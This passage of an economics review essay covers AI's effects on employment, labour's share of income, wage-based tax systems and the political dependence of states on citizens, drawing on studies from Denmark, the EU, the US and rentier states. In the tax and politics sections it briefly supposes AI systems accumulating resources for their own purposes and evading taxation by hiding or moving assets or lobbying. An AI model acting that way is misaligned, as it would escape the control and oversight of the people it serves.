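Denmark offers a more direct test because researchers there can link surveys on AI use to government records of pay, hours and employment. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. They compared workers who used chatbots on the job with similar workers who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

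They found no effect on earnings, hours or wages up to December 2024, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The result held for daily chatbot users and for people who reported large time savings, and none of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect. They also found the same fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs as in the US, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not.

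That last finding is some evidence against the view that firms are replacing beginners with AI, but it is not conclusive. AI could reduce hiring even at firms that don't use it, for example if they lose customers to firms that do, or if they postpone hiring until they know what AI can do. Comparing the two sets of firms would miss any effect that AI has on both. The Danish records also end before AI agents became common.

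About 8 percent of chatbot users in these firms had taken on new tasks because of the technology even where employers did nothing to promote it, and about 17 percent where employers did. The new tasks included checking the output and fitting the tools into existing procedures. They are a form of reinstatement, which counteracts displacement, but nobody has yet measured whether they would make up for large losses. Chatbot users who changed occupation saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to affect the average.

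Results from other countries are mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a Swedish study in which young people's employment or hiring fell in jobs exposed to AI, and a German one that found no significant effect on workers aged 20 to 29 after accounting for remote work and the recession. A third study, covering 110 economies, found that job advertisements fell in exposed occupations after ChatGPT, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors.

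The clearest early effects are in freelance work, where clients can change suppliers quickly. Four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs on one platform had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Another study it cites found that demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent.

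### Layoffs that firms attribute to AI

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, cut nearly half of its roughly 10,000 staff in February 2026 and attributed the decision to AI. A company might say this because AI already does the work, because managers expect it to do so soon, or because it hired too many people and prefers an explanation that investors will like. The last possibility is hard to exclude because Block had expanded quickly during the pandemic. Better evidence would show whether the remaining staff keep up the same volume of payments, software and customer support without Block rehiring or using more contractors, and whether similar companies that had grown as fast, but used less AI, made cuts of the same size.

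Even if AI caused all of Block's job losses, they would be hard to see in national figures. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so it would take about 34 cuts of that size, with none of the workers finding another job, to raise the unemployment rate by a tenth of a percentage point.

Managers' accounts of AI's effect on jobs differ too much to be reliable measurements. In a British Standards Institution survey of more than 850 executives, 39 percent said AI had already led to cuts in entry-level roles (Jacobs, *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted US*, October 2025). But in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten executives had seen no effect on employment. One reason to doubt the more dramatic accounts, according to Acemoglu, is that managers are under pressure "to do something with AI". Workers' impressions aren't much better evidence.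 KERA News reported that 47 percent of recent graduates thought AI had already affected hiring in their field.

If AI layoffs were common, separations should be rising in exposed jobs, but in the ADP data they are falling. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed workers with degrees. According to Infobae, Anders Humlum told NPR that the firms spending most on AI subscriptions are the ones hiring most. But growing firms tend to buy more of everything.

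Managers' plans fit the pattern in the payroll records. Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra staff. Half considered standardised tasks, and half considered tasks that needed judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of both beginners and experienced workers over the next two years, with a larger reduction for beginners. These answers describe intentions, which the managers may not act on.

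### Labour's share of national income

The share of US income that goes to workers fell from 67.8 to 58.4 percent between 1987 and 2019, before ChatGPT was released, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures cited in *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026). Economists have blamed technology, foreign competition, the growing market power of large firms, weaker unions and an ageing population, but they disagree about how much each contributed. Citrini Research's figure of 56 percent of GDP for 2024 may reflect a further decline or a different definition.

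The measured fall in labour's share depends heavily on definitions. A plumber who owns her van and tools has a single income, and statisticians must decide how much of it is pay for work. GDP also includes spending that only replaces worn-out equipment. Software wears out faster than buildings, so as firms use more of it, replacement takes up a larger part of GDP and labour's share falls, even if owners end up no richer. For their own estimates, Autor and Kausik use another series, which falls by only about 0.1 percent a year from 1954 to 2019. That adds up to about 6 percent of its starting level, compared with a fall of 14 percent in half the time in the figures from 1987.

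Pay rises whenever output per hour grows faster than labour's share shrinks, as happened in the US after 1954. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling share itself helped to raise wages, because it came from automation that made workers more productive. By their estimate, a 1 percent fall in the share raises the average US wage by 2.4 percent. For example, if output per hour is 100 dollars and labour's share is 60 percent, workers get 60 dollars an hour. A 1 percent fall takes the share to 59.4 percent, so output per hour would have to rise to about 103.40 dollars for pay to rise by 2.4 percent, to about 61.40 dollars.

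They attribute about 16 percent of US real wage growth from 1954 to 2019 to this effect, and estimate that labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve industrial countries they studied. In the eleven countries other than the US, the share rose on average between 1995 and 2021, so the claim that a lower share would have raised wages there rests entirely on the model.

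The size of the estimate depends on the unit used to count capital, which should not matter. The formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked. For 200 dollars of capital the logarithm is about 5.3, but for the same amount written as 0.2 thousand dollars it is about −1.6. In the simplest version of the formula, that change would turn the wage gain from a lower labour share into a loss. The history shows that wages and labour's share can move in opposite directions, but the 2.4 percent estimate is weak evidence that more automation would raise wages now.

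Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets. They expect wages to fall if dominant firms reduce labour's share of income by raising prices or holding down pay.

### How large an effect could be hidden

The payroll data give a rough upper limit for the effect on beginners. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and in November 2022, 57 percent of them worked in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI. If the whole 21-point difference in growth between exposed and other jobs were jobs lost to AI, this age group would have lost about 12 percent of its jobs (57 percent of 21 points). That is less than 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample. The same loss across the whole country would raise unemployment by about one percentage point if nobody affected found other work. Many would find other work, and the smaller gap in the national survey also suggests a lower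 figure.

This limit covers only effects that differ between exposed and less exposed jobs, so it would miss a slowdown in hiring across the whole economy. The Danish limit of 2 percent is also an average, so a tenth of chatbot users could have lost 20 percent of their earnings if the others lost nothing and the losers did not belong to a group that Humlum and Vestergaard examined separately.

Job losses among young workers would barely change labour's share of income. If employers stopped paying 1 percent of all wages and the money went to owners, the share would fall by a little over half a percentage point, or about two years of decline at the 1987–2019 trend. Young workers earn less than average, so the effect of losing their jobs would be smaller. Consumer spending would be an even poorer guide to these job losses, since it also depends on interest rates, share prices and what owners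 do with the money.

An effect of this size is too small to confirm or rule out a fast-moving loop, but it is growing. The gap for young workers widened by about 4 points in the year to June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 30 percent around the end of 2028. Even then, the shortfall would be less than 2 percent of all jobs unless it spread to older workers. Among 26- to 30-year-olds, employment in the most exposed jobs has fallen 5 to 7 points behind employment in the least exposed, depending on the sample of firms. Only the larger figure is statistically significant.

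## Tax systems that depend on wages

Most rich countries tax income from work more heavily than income from capital. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, governments collect less tax per unit of output even if tax rates stay the same. Spending may rise at the same time, because people who lose work claim benefits and voters tend to want more public services as the economy grows. If governments close the gap by cutting staff, wage income falls further, which reduces tax revenue again.

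Taxes on work, including social contributions, brought in 51.5 percent of EU tax revenue in 2024, against 26.8 percent from consumption and 21.6 percent from capital, according to the European Commission's *Annual Report on Taxation 2026*. Total tax revenue comes to 39.4 percent of GDP. The US share is harder to determine because the individual income tax covers both wages and investment income. Payroll taxes, which fall only on work, bring in about a third of federal revenue, and the individual income tax about half. The share of federal revenue from work is therefore between a third and five sixths, and probably above half, since most of the income that people declare is wages.

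Here is an illustrative economy in which automation raises output by 12 percent and splits it evenly between labour and capital:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 112 |
| Labour income (tax rate 33 percent) | 60 | 56 |
| Capital income (tax rate 15 percent) | 40 | 56 |
| Revenue | 25.8 | 26.9 |
| Revenue as share of output | 25.8% | 24.0% |
| Public spending that keeps pace with output | 25.8 | 28.9 |

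The government has more money than before and is short by about 2 only because its spending grew with the economy. Raising the tax rate on capital from 15 to 18.6 percent would close the gap if owners did not respond by investing less or moving their income abroad.

### An estimate for the European Union

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates the fiscal effects of AI in the EU. It divides the economy into a market sector and public services such as health care and education. Based on 2023 data, it calculates that machines do about 54 percent of tasks in the market sector and 22 percent in public services. In its benchmark scenario, AI raises these shares by 5 percentage points in the market sector and 2.5 in public services, and each newly automated task at first costs 20 percent less than before.

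The 5-point shift is a scenario, not a forecast. Labour's share of income has fallen by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points a year in recent decades, and at that pace the shift would take 25 to 50 years. The budget effects are urgent only if AI makes it happen much faster.

In the benchmark, output grows by 12 percent, wages by 2.8 percent and capital income by 23 percent. About 4.5 percent of value added (roughly, GDP before taxes on products) moves from labour to capital. The average EU tax rate is 37.0 percent on labour income and 19.6 percent on capital income, so governments lose 17.4 cents on each euro that moves, or 0.79 percent of value added. Public services rely heavily on staff, so when wages rise across the economy, their costs rise faster than those of other goods (Baumol's cost disease), which adds another 0.09 points to the budget loss.

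Together, these effects raise the deficit before interest payments by 0.87 points, about two thirds of the increase in age-related public spending that the European Commission projects from 2022 to 2070.

The result depends most on what governments do about public services. In the benchmark, services grow by 11.3 percent, the amount people would want if they paid for them directly. If governments provided the same number of school places, operations and care hours as before, the deficit would fall by 1.54 points, because a fixed set of services costs less relative to a larger economy. Private consumption would grow by 17 percent. Services could grow by 7.3 percent without changing the deficit.

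| Change in the deficit, in points of value added | Services follow demand | Services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| No further automation in public services | +0.83 | −1.29 |
| Equal automation in both sectors | +0.92 | −1.78 |
| No growth in the capital stock | +0.47 | −0.34 |
| Foreigners own all new capital and pay tax at home | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Foreigners own all new capital and pay tax where they use it | +0.8 | +0.2 |

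Automating public services faster slightly worsens the deficit if the supply of services follows demand. Automation lowers their cost, but it also adds to output, which raises demand for services, and all the extra income goes to lightly taxed capital.

Foreign ownership matters because many of the companies that sell AI to Europe are American. If foreign investors finance all the new machines and pay capital tax only in their own countries, EU governments lose the capital tax and also the consumption tax on money the owners spend elsewhere. Keeping public services fixed is then no longer enough to close the budget gap. If foreign owners pay capital tax where they use the machines, most of the gap added by foreign ownership disappears.

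When services follow demand, the deficit rises in all 27 member states, by between 0.41 points in Luxembourg and 1.43 in Slovakia. It falls in all of them when services stay fixed. The ranking mostly follows the gap between the tax rates on labour and capital, which is 29 points in Slovakia and 7 in Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Greece ranks second only because the economists count self-employed people's income as capital income. When they count two thirds of it as pay for work, Greece drops to 23rd.

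The benchmark assumes that pensions and other cash benefits, which amount to 17.6 percent of value added, grow as fast as the economy. If they rose only with wages, their cost would fall by about 1.5 percentage points of value added, more than enough to cover the deficit. This would come at pensioners' expense, because their benefits would grow more slowly than the economy.

Bastani and colleagues say their results probably understate the pressure, mainly because their model assumes full employment. They also leave out interest on public debt, differences between groups of workers, and reinstatement. They take the pace of automation as given and do not work out which taxes would be best.

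### Whether the shortfall feeds on itself

The assumption of full employment also stops the loop. If public employees who lose their jobs quickly find others at the same pay, a spending cut saves as much as it appears to.

Suppose that none of the public employees who lose their jobs find other work, and that the state pays them benefits worth half their old salaries. In the EU figures, about 78 cents of each euro that governments spend on producing public services goes to staff, and about 29 cents of that comes back as tax. When a government cuts one euro, it loses the 29 cents in tax and pays 39 cents in benefits, so it saves only 32 cents. The loop gain, the share of each cut that is lost this way, is about two thirds, so closing a budget gap of one euro takes about three euros of cuts.

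If half the staff found equal work, the gain would be one third, and 1.5 euros of cuts would close a one-euro shortfall. Neither figure includes the sales that shops lose when dismissed staff spend less, which would raise the gain. But on these numbers the fiscal loop enlarges a shortfall without making it grow indefinitely, and a government can avoid the loop altogether by raising a tax on something other than wages.

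### Growth and public debt

The opposing argument is that AI will make the economy grow so fast that public debt becomes easier to carry. The Trump administration assumes growth of 3 percent a year, where others assume 2 percent. Based on this growth, tariffs and lower interest rates, it projects that the US deficit will halve over ten years instead of doubling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026).

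An extra percentage point of growth a year for ten years would make the economy about 10 percent larger. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, estimates that AI will make US output only 1 percent higher by 2036, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune values that gain at potentially several hundred billion dollars. If the gain were 400 billion dollars and governments took a quarter of it in tax, they would collect 100 billion. The deficits in CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* average about 2.4 trillion dollars a year, so that revenue would cover about 4 percent of them.

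Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News that he would assume AI adds more to annual productivity growth than the CBO's 0.1 percentage points. He still doubted that the budget would improve. Faster growth would help "if no actions are taken to respond to the disruptions", he said, but he neither expects nor recommends inaction. He was discussing *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), which examines US debt under several combinations of faster growth, job displacement, inequality and a higher capital share. The CBO's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy* describes even the direction of AI's effect on revenue and spending as uncertain.

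The shift towards capital offsets part of the revenue gain from growth in the US too. Iselin and Nunn, excerpted on TaxProf Blog (2026), estimate that in their rapid-growth scenario AI raises tax revenue by about half as much as it would if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income. They add that if AI made pay more unequal, revenue could go up, presumably because high earners pay higher rates.

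Both sides can be right, because a larger economy lowers the debt ratio once, while a higher deficit adds to the debt every year. Suppose a country owes 80 percent of its GDP and AI makes the economy 12 percent larger. The debt falls to about 71 percent of GDP without any repayment. If the deficit is also higher by 0.87 percentage points of GDP each year, the extra borrowing cancels that fall in about ten years, ignoring interest.

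Political decisions can outweigh all of this. The 2025 US tax law lowered the CBO's ten-year projection of federal revenue by $4.9 trillion, according to the American Action Forum.

### Which taxes still work as wages shrink

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask what governments should tax if AI eventually does nearly all valuable work, though they do not predict that it will. In the first of the two stages they consider, people earn little from work but still consume most of what the economy produces.

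A labour tax then runs into a ceiling, because people work less as the rate rises and because wages are a smaller part of output:

*maximum revenue as a share of output* = *labour share* / (1 + *response of work to take-home pay* × *labour share*)

If a 1 percent rise in take-home pay makes people work 0.5 percent more, which is an assumed value, the ceiling looks like this:

| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue, share of output |
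|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |

American governments collect about 25 percent of GDP from all taxes. If the labour share were 30 percent, they could raise that much from work alone only by taking 87 percent of every wage.

Korinek and Lockwood would move to consumption taxes instead. A worker who earns 100 and pays a 20 percent wage tax can buy goods worth 80. With a 25 percent tax on purchases and no wage tax, she can also buy goods worth 80. But people who live on existing wealth also pay the consumption tax. Because the rate is the same this year and next, nobody gains by spending early, whereas a tax on the ordinary return to savings makes waiting less worthwhile.

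Replacing all other US taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent. In the European benchmark, private consumption is about 82 percent of value added, so raising the average consumption tax by roughly one percentage point would be enough to close the gap.

People evade very high consumption taxes, or avoid them by doing for themselves what they would otherwise buy, such as washing dishes by hand instead of using a dishwasher. Economists now mostly advise taxing all goods alike, but Korinek and Lockwood think higher rates on some goods could become worthwhile to limit these effects. Korinek and Lockwood also see a case for taxing ordinary returns to capital if governments cannot raise consumption taxes far enough. Some economists, including Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, already recommend taxing capital income, including these returns.

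The other tax they favour is on rents, which are returns above what an investor needs to go ahead. If a company would build a data centre for a 10 percent return and earns 30 percent, a government could in principle take most of the extra 20 points without stopping the project. Land, radio spectrum and some unique datasets also earn rents. But if nine in ten AI ventures fail, a 30 percent return on the tenth may only be fair compensation for the risk, and a tax office can't easily distinguish that from a rent.

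### Taxing autonomous AI as a harvest

In the second stage, AI systems own most capital and reinvest most of what they produce, so taxes on wages and consumption would miss most of the income. This could happen if a few owners who already have everything they want let their AI companies keep growing, or if AI systems accumulated resources for their own purposes. Governments would then have to tax the capital itself.

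Korinek and Lockwood compare the AI system's capital to a growing tree. Harvesting more feeds people today but leaves a smaller tree for next year. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at around 4 percent. The tax applies to the whole stock that remains after the AI system's own spending, not just to its profit.

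Suppose that stock would grow by 20 percent a year without tax:

| Annual tax on the stock | First harvest, from a starting stock of 100 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.8 | The harvest grows by about 15 percent a year |
| 16.7% | 20 | The harvest stays at 20 |
| 25% | 30 | The harvest shrinks by 10 percent a year |

The 4 percent harvest overtakes the constant one after about ten years. Whether that is worth the wait depends on how much people want to even out their consumption over time. Korinek and Lockwood find that with a stronger and more commonly assumed preference for doing so, the best rate in this fast-growing case is about 11 percent, because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to give up consumption now.

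The model's hardest assumption is that the government can collect whatever tax rate it sets and that the AI system doesn't change its own spending in response. The comparison to a tree hides this assumption, because a tree cannot avoid being harvested by moving assets to another country, hiding them or lobbying.

### Taxes on tokens, compute, robots and profits

Some proposals would tax AI directly. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to study a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI companies use to measure and bill the use of their models. A 10 percent tax on a $1 charge would raise 10 cents for the country where the customer is. Business customers would be exempt. Other proposals would tax computing power, robots or the profits of AI companies.

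The table combines the two papers' assessments with rough sums for scale. Neither paper estimates how much a tax on tokens, compute or robots would raise.

| Tax on | What it raises | How payers avoid it | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 10.5 percent of GDP in the EU (2023) | Unrecorded sales, doing the work at home | Choice between market and home-made goods |
| Tokens, final users only | Under 7 billion dollars a year from a 10 percent tax on OpenAI's sales | Under-reporting tokens, running a free model on one's own machines | Consumers' use of AI |
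| Compute | At most about 70 billion dollars from a 10 percent tax on four US companies' 2026 investment | Building data centres abroad, needing less compute for the same output | Investment in AI and in firms that use it |
| Robots | Depends on the definition of a robot | Classing the robot as ordinary machinery | Investment in some machines but not others |
| Profits | 8.5 percent of GDP in the EU, from all capital taxes (2023) | Moving patents and software to low-tax countries | Little if it reaches only rents, otherwise investment |

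The token figure assumes that OpenAI's annualised revenue is near 70 billion dollars, as Axios reported. The compute figure assumes that the four companies still invest the planned 725 billion dollars. By comparison, a tax of one percentage point on all US consumption would raise more than 200 billion dollars a year.

For the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing compute and robots except as a fallback, because such taxes make production less efficient and leave less output to share. This advice suits AI companies, including Korinek's current employer, Anthropic, but it follows a general result that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. A tax meant to curb excessive automation, like the one Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose, has a different purpose and could succeed while raising very little revenue.

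The token tax has two weaknesses. First, business use is exempt, so a bank that replaces its call centre staff with AI pays nothing, and the tax does not replace the revenue lost on their wages. Second, Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing compute partly because a company that halves the compute behind an answer would halve its compute tax but not its token tax, but they define the token tax as a percentage of the bill, so it also shrinks whenever competition cuts prices. In practice it would be a sales tax on AI services, which Korinek and Lockwood suggest collecting through existing value-added tax systems.

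Irwin and colleagues would have cloud providers check the token counts that AI companies report. If a count is unreliable, the AI company would pay a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. If that fails too, outside auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods do not yet work reliably and that companies running models on their own hardware would escape the checks.

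The token tax is most attractive for countries that buy AI but have no AI industry, because it is collected where people use the model, wherever the owner is based. That addresses part of the foreign-ownership problem in the European estimates. The tax also risks retaliation. The US threatened several European countries with tariffs when they introduced digital services taxes, which fell mainly on American companies. Irwin and colleagues therefore suggest that groups of countries, such as the EU, act together.

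## Whether governments would still depend on their citizens

A government that replaces lost wage taxes with taxes on consumption, capital or AI companies can balance its budget, but it may come to depend on different people. When most revenue comes from work, the treasury loses money if workers are ill, poorly educated or unemployed, so even a selfish government has a reason to pay for clinics and schools. That reason is weaker if most revenue comes from a few owners of data centres.

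Several writers conclude that AI could damage the social contract even in a country that it makes rich. Their argument has four steps:

1. Rulers share power and provide services because they need people as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI could take over what people do in each of these roles.
3. Rulers would then have less reason to share power and provide services.
4. Citizens who had lost influence would find it harder to win it back.

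The last step makes this a feedback loop, because each loss of influence makes the next one easier. Without that step, voters could reverse the change at an election. None of these writers estimates how strongly each loss adds to the next, and no state yet gets most of its revenue from AI. The evidence comes instead from the history of voting rights and from rentier states, which get most of their revenue from an asset such as oil.

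### What people can withhold

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of this dependence in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people influence institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because no economy, army or court has ever worked without them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent.

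| Role | What people can withhold | How AI could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | Earnings, and willingness to pay without coercion | Profits from AI become the main source of revenue |
| Workers | Labour, by striking or leaving | AI and robots do the work |
| Soldiers and police | Obedience, or protection against a coup | Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| Officials and judges | Strict enforcement of a rule they think wrong | AI drafts laws, decides cases and runs offices |

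This account does not require anyone to want more power. A ministry automates its benefits office because that is cheaper, and an army buys autonomous weapons because a rival army has them. Crime might fall and public services might improve. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems for drafting laws and even for knowing what the existing law was.

Taxes on work still supply just over half of EU tax revenue. Even in the benchmark scenario of Bastani and colleagues, that share would fall only to about 48 percent if consumption taxes kept pace with output.

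### Who would stop needing whom

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten those institutions' hold on power. If AI brings in the money instead, the first reason disappears. Parents may still prefer a human teacher, but the state would gain little by funding the school. Drago and Laine expect international competition to make this worse, since a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind one that did not.

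In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a similar outcome as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility. Carvalho argues that economic classes have always needed each other. Even a feudal lord depended on the peasants who grew his food and on his steward and blacksmith. With advanced robots, a family that owned a car factory could convert it to make household robots, which would then grow food and cotton on the family's land. The family would sell nothing and pay no wages, so the state would have no transactions to tax. Carvalho adds that this could happen even if AI were cheap and no company dominated it, because anyone who already had capital could manage without workers.

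The Nobel laureate Roger Myerson is more specific about which jobs matter. *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Myerson, 2026), published in September, divides workers into "networkers", who could work from home during the pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to be present. Networkers take in text, data and images, apply what they know, and produce more text, data and images. AI can learn to imitate this work from examples. Networkers also help to run large organisations.

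Myerson contrasts this with nineteenth-century technology. Motors replaced muscles, while the telegraph and its successors gave people more information to work on. The demand for people who could process it created a large, literate middle class, which may have helped democracy spread. AI could send such workers back to local, physical work and leave fewer people directing larger organisations.

Chan and colleagues are concerned that rapid AI progress could undermine the checks between states, companies and branches of government, which work only while nobody can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre the rest. If AI research accelerated sharply, a government with a modest military lead might make it decisive, and people with secret access to the best systems could use them to sway key decision-makers. Over a longer period, automating the main functions of the state could mean that seizing power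 requires the cooperation of fewer people.

These versions require very different amounts of automation. The versions from Drago and Laine and from Carvalho need AI to do nearly all paid work. Myerson's needs it to do only desk work, and Chan and colleagues' could come true with full employment and an unchanged tax system. Low unemployment is therefore good evidence that the incentives Drago and Laine describe haven't yet changed much, but it is little help in judging the risk of a sudden seizure of power. US payroll records don't show Myerson's reversal either. Employment in the jobs most exposed to AI has kept growing, though a little more slowly than total employment.

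### Why elites gave up power

The claim that rulers share power because they need people is partly historical. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed taxes and soldiers. In a different, influential account, rulers conceded the vote because they were afraid.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, ask why a nineteenth-century elite that feared revolution would give up its monopoly on power instead of offering people higher wages or poor relief. They argue that promises of such benefits were not credible, because the elite could stop paying once the danger had passed. Extending the vote changed who would make later decisions, so it committed the elite to redistributing income in the future.

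As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose people can organise a revolt in only one year out of five, and expect to gain 100 from it over the next ten years. In a year of unrest, the elite offers to pay them 20. People know that it will pay again only when they next threaten it, so over ten years they expect 20 + (9 × 0.2 × 20) = 56, and they revolt. Giving them the vote, which is worth 12 a year to them, or 120 over ten years, prevents the revolt. If they could organise in four years out of five, occasional payments would be worth 164, and the elite could keep its power by paying whenever they threatened to revolt.

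Suppose AI surveillance then cut the expected gain from a revolt to 50. Occasional payments worth 56 would be enough to prevent one, so the elite would not need to concede the vote. If the gain fell to zero, the elite would not need to concede anything.

In this theory, rulers respond to the chance of a successful revolt, and where the state gets its money matters only indirectly. A government could therefore get all its revenue from AI profits and still have reason to fear its citizens. Carvalho, who builds on this theory, argues that AI would remove that fear because unrest could no longer stop production and police could detect and suppress it more easily.

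Toke Aidt, Gabriel Leon and others have tested the theory on several periods. Their summary, *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, covers nineteenth-century Europe, Africa in recent decades, and Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832. They find that credible threats of revolution regularly led governments to reform in advance. For Africa, they used droughts to separate the effect of riots from that of other political changes. Their column, republished by Naked Capitalism as *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015), reports that riots set off by drought raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. This figure would be too high if drought also weakened governments in other ways, such as by reducing their revenue.

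Drought leads to riots partly because people who lose income have less to lose by challenging the government. The same would be true of people who lost their jobs to AI. If AI replaced many workers before it made policing much more effective, the threat to rulers and citizens' bargaining power could both rise for a time. The order in which AI takes over different roles may therefore matter as much as how many it eventually takes over.

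The British evidence is more disputed. Rural workers rioted across much of England between the elections of 1830 and 1831, and constituencies close to these Swing riots elected more reformers. But Aidt and Franck's method for isolating the riots' effect gives estimates two to five times as large as a simple comparison between places does. The gap may come from the assumption that riots had the same effect everywhere, and without that assumption the riots no longer look decisive.

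There are several rival explanations of why elites extended the vote:

- **Economic development.** In modernization theory, democracy follows from growing wealth. *Democracy, Democratization, Institutions and Inequality* (2025) contrasts this with Acemoglu and Robinson's emphasis on institutions and on how inequality affects elites' choices. In *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, their study of the 1832 reform, Aidt and Franck found limited support for modernization theory.
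- **Public opinion and political advantage.** Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, examined how members of Parliament voted on reform on 22 March 1831. They found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform mattered, as well as testing for political expedience and fear of revolution.
- **Rivalry within the elite.** Carvalho cites work by Lizzeri and Persico and by Llavador and Oxoby on competition between elite groups. A party of industrialists might, for example, give the vote to city workers because it expects their support against landowners.

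AI's effect on democracy would depend on what produces democracy. If growth by itself does, AI might strengthen it. If peaceful campaigning does, citizens would keep some influence without being economically necessary. If elite rivalry does, the danger is that AI might unite the elite, which is what worries Carvalho. He thinks a narrow group with shared interests might no longer see a use for elections, which earlier elites used to share power among themselves.

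Kulveit and colleagues also point to autocracies that educated their people because they needed skilled workers. They say this schooling helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies about two generations later. If schooling takes that long to change a political system, a weaker incentive to provide it could take decades to have its full effect.

### What oil states show

Rentier states are the closest thing to a test. The political scientist Michael Ross made the best-known case that oil harms democracy in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were more authoritarian, both inside and outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities did not. He considered three explanations: that oil income lets governments keep taxes low and spend generously,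 that it pays for police and soldiers, and that it brings growth without the changes in education and work that usually come with it.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), that comparing countries cannot separate the effect of oil from the effects of their other differences. Suppose a kingdom was autocratic in 1900, found oil in 1940 and was still autocratic in 1990. Comparing it with Denmark could suggest that oil made it autocratic, even though it was autocratic before it found oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and many of their tests suggested that they became less so.

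Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long series mixes two periods. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the income from oil. Many governments then nationalised the industry, and Ross and Andersen find that oil hindered transitions to democracy only after this. If they are right, oil's political effect depends on who collects the money. By the same reasoning, a country whose AI profits go to lightly taxed companies would not be a rentier state. Its problem would be the companies' power, as in Carvalho's account, where the AI industry agrees to higher taxes in return for influence over government spending.

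Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti that found most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, while those that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm. Norway is the usual example. Its oil fund is worth more than 1.7 trillion dollars, or over 300,000 dollars per person. Steinar Holden, an economist who advised Norway's finance ministry, has warned against treating the country as a model, because it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and already had honest officials, working courts and a critical press when it found oil.

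Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their revenue, and write that the curse is taking hold when other countries' accounts begin to look like those of resource states. In 2022, corporate taxes brought in 11.5 percent of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil. By their own figures, this is a poor warning sign, because countries with similar revenue shares can fare very differently. Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil and is one of the richest democracies in the world. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining, and nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than 2.15 dollars a day in 2024.

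Autocracies differ a great deal too. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of two countries that each had resource income of slightly more than 8,000 dollars per person between 1995 and 2014, and that had each been under the same ruler since the 1970s:

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
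| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Change | −94% | −59% |
| Public services | Grew rapidly | Barely exist outside the security forces |

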